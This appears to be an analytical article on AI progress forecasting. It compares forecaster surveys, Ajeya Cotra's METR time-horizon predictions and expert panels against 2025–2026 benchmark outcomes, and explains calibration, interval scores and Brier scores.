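A larger training run could explain a single step. The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculated that Anthropic had used about 10^27 operations to train Mythos. That would be roughly on the industry's long-term trend but could still have been a big increase for Anthropic. If it was, later models would return to a slower pace. METR's conclusion that compute growth had not accelerated is evidence against this explanation, but because of the redactions, readers largely cannot check that conclusion.

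If the speed-up was a one-time change and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If AI's help with research keeps increasing the pace, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. Globaia cites an analysis in which Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman found that a one-time jump fits the data as well as such a feedback loop does. METR saw no clear obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

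## Surveys of forecasters, and how their predictions turned out

Several of Epoch AI's curves fit past progress about equally well but give different predictions for 2027, so forecasters have to use judgment to choose between them. Surveys test that judgment, because many people answer the same questions about what will happen by a given date and anyone can later compare the answers with events. Few such comparisons exist for AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can tell whether events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

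### What forecasters expected of 2025

In December 2024, AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counted 421 respondents, most of whom AI Digest reached through its monthly AI newsletter and the social network X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

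| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
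| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast for computer use was almost 13 points too low. It would have been about six points too low against 66.3%, the result Epoch AI first used. The higher result, which gives the 13-point gap, matches Simular's ten-attempt score. Respondents who expected low scores tended to think that language models would struggle with images, while those who expected high scores saw the tasks as engineering problems that could be solved with time and effort. Epoch AI thinks the first group overestimated the difficulty because an agent can do much of OSWorld without clicking, which few people knew at the time.

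Respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where their forecasts were too low. Some argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents were too optimistic, partly because they expected scores to reach the ceiling of about 90% quickly. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

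Respondents did worst on revenue, which they underestimated even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone else. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. But even a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, at the upper end of the growth rates many respondents used, would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

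### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For numerical questions, this means about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the true value. In the 2025 survey, the share ranged from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and was 86% on OSWorld. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of 906 intervals contained the true value, which looks like excellent calibration.

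However, those 906 intervals were predictions of only seven outcomes. If revenue had reached $20 billion instead of $30 billion, dozens of misses would probably have been hits. Only about a third to two-fifths of those who answered a question gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

Calibration alone also rewards vagueness, since an interval from 0 to 100% for OSWorld could never miss. The interval score corrects this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for results that fall outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearer end. With a result of 72.6%, an interval from 40% to 80% scores 40, while one from 55% to 65% scores 10 + 10 × 7.6, or 86.

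For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

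The interval score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used such rules to compare their curves for METR's data.

A forecast should also beat a simple trend. The best OSWorld score rose from 12.2% to 24.5% between April and December 2024. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches about 54% at the end of 2025. The survey's median of 60% missed the actual result by about a third less than the curve did, so the forecasters' judgment did add something here. However, two points make a weak trend, and XLANG Lab had repaired the test in the meantime.

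### Who did well, and why the ranking misleads

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were no better than the rest at forecasting results on AI research benchmarks, even though progress that year was fast. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the rest, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant.

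AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reader would infer from the respondents' roughly correct benchmark forecasts that their median date of 2030 was also about right. The two groups' equal scores undercut that inference. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AI will replace workers, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real work.

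Some respondents also had more information than others. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st of 413 overall but eighth among the 138 people who had answered before the announcement. The AI Futures Project helped run the survey, and its staff also competed in it, though Eli Lifland, who decided how to grade and score the answers, kept his own name off the leaderboard.

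Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model put human-level AI around 2050, came third. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, but most other respondents must have lost more points on other questions. Her forecasts for 2026 are unusually easy to check because she gave ranges and explained how she reached them.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4.8 hours.

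Her range implied a doubling every 8 months to reach 15 hours by New Year, every 5.7 months to reach 24 hours, and every 4.3 months to reach 40 hours. She had started from METR's trend since 2019, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and had raised the figure in case the recent speed-up was real.

In the same data, the trend on METR's original tasks led to about 26 hours for models released since 2023 and about 62 hours for those released since 2024. Her median was therefore close to the middle trend, but she gave the fastest one less than a 20% chance.

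METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra had written in a second post on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too conservative. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

This one measurement should not have changed her forecast much, because it exceeded the value her median implied by no more than its typical error. At the growth rate behind her median, the best model in early February would have had a horizon of about 6.5 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours was 0.9 doublings higher. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

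If both the expectation and the measurement have roughly bell-shaped errors on a scale of doublings, the right adjustment is

shift = surprise × σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_m²)

Here σ_e and σ_m are the uncertainties of the expectation and the measurement. If Cotra was as unsure of her expectation as METR was of its measurement, she should have moved halfway from her expectation to the measurement, which raises the December median from 24 hours to about 33. If she was surer, with an uncertainty of half a doubling, the new median is about 28 hours. Even if she had treated the 12-hour measurement as exact, her original growth rate would have given only about 45 hours.

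To get from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double every three and a half months. She must therefore have changed her mind about the growth rate as well, and she had other reasons for doing so. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. METR's revised tasks, published after her January forecast, showed faster growth too.

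Cotra also suspected that very long tasks are often bundles of shorter ones, just as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred half-minute tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She didn't expect this to work fully, because planning the division is itself hard. The argument also fits badly with METR's measure, since METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

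The reported horizon of about 40 hours in November suggests that she was right to raise her forecast but raised it too far. Her January median was too low by about 0.7 doublings, and her revised guess was too high by at least 1.3. A stronger result before New Year would reduce the second error. An outcome near the top of her original range is consistent with good calibration, because she had given a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed that range.

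### Birthday parties and weddings

Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. She assessed them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, and could probably write a passable visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably achieved only one, producing publishable mathematics. She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

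The two tasks closest to everyday computer use were lagging. The easier one was to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which meant finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies and ordering food within a budget. Cotra felt that every component existed, but she could find no clear example of an agent doing the whole job. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond agents' abilities, which she blamed on weak reliability and judgment.

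She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, so that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. That hasn't happened at OpenAI, where people still came up with most of the key ideas behind the latest models. This is only weak evidence against her forecast, because we would expect the same result 90% of the time if the true chance was 10%, and 99% of the time if it was 1%.

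In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

### Other forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have bet on copies of two of the survey's questions. Their probabilities in March for *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. Cotra had predicted 169 in January, almost exactly what the index's recent growth of 15.5 points a year implied. By November, the best score was 174, though Epoch AI's recalculations may account for some of the difference.

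The other market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had a median of about 3.9 months, close to the reported 3.6. Both markets were small, with 24 and 63 traders, and the March prices reflected two months of news that Cotra didn't have. Nobody can grade her $110 billion revenue forecast yet, because it depends on December's sales.

Larger panels did worse on time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that began on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey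 closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, METR's original rate. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Mythos Preview's figure would reach eight hours by autumn 2026. A fifth of the reported 40-hour horizon is also eight hours, so a model may already have reached this milestone.

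The panel's long-range answers are harder to interpret because respondents had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error involving another question framed this way.

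The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has the longest record, having graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its predictions about products and companies' behaviour were more accurate than those about investment deals and geopolitics. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this did not happen until 2022.

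This record can't show calibration, because the predictions carry no probabilities. Whether a 48% success rate is good depends on how difficult the predictions were. The writers also grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for every verdict. Only two of their ten predictions for the latest year came fully true, compared with 31 of 59 in earlier years. A forecaster with a constant success rate of 53% would do that badly in about one year in 25, and would have roughly a one-in-four chance of doing so at least once in eight years.

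### Did judgment beat extrapolation?

The table compares several forecasts with simple trends. The trends for the index and for time horizons continue the growth measured at or shortly before the forecast date.

| Forecast | Judgment | Simple trend | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% (survey) | 54% | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's index, end of 2026 | 169 (Cotra, January) | 169 | 174 |
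| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra, January) | 20, 26 or 62 hours, depending on the period | About 40 hours |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours (Cotra, by early March) | 44 hours, using METR's revised tasks and the trend since 2023 | About 40 hours |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts, spring) | About 6 hours, using the trend since 2023 | Probably about 8 hours |

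On OSWorld, forecasters' judgment was slightly more accurate than extrapolating the trend. On time horizons, extrapolating the trend since 2023 was more accurate than either of Cotra's guesses or the expert panel's forecast, but extrapolating the trend since 2019 was less accurate than her first guess. Choosing between those periods in January also required judgment. The clearest mistakes were keeping an outdated growth rate, as the panel apparently did, and overreacting to a dramatic result.

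People also underestimated changes for which they had no good trend to extrapolate. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of the pace of progress.

These comparisons are correlated because the same models set the records on most benchmarks, so one strong release can make many forecasts look too cautious at once. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

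The respondents also chose to take part. Newsletter readers who enjoy forecasting AI may be better informed than other people, but they read the same news and may share the same mistakes, so asking more questions about different topics would help more than recruiting another 400 of them. A standard statistical test needs about 35 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster whose 80% intervals are right 80% of the time from one whose intervals are right only 60% of the time, and the 2025 survey had seven questions with numerical answers.
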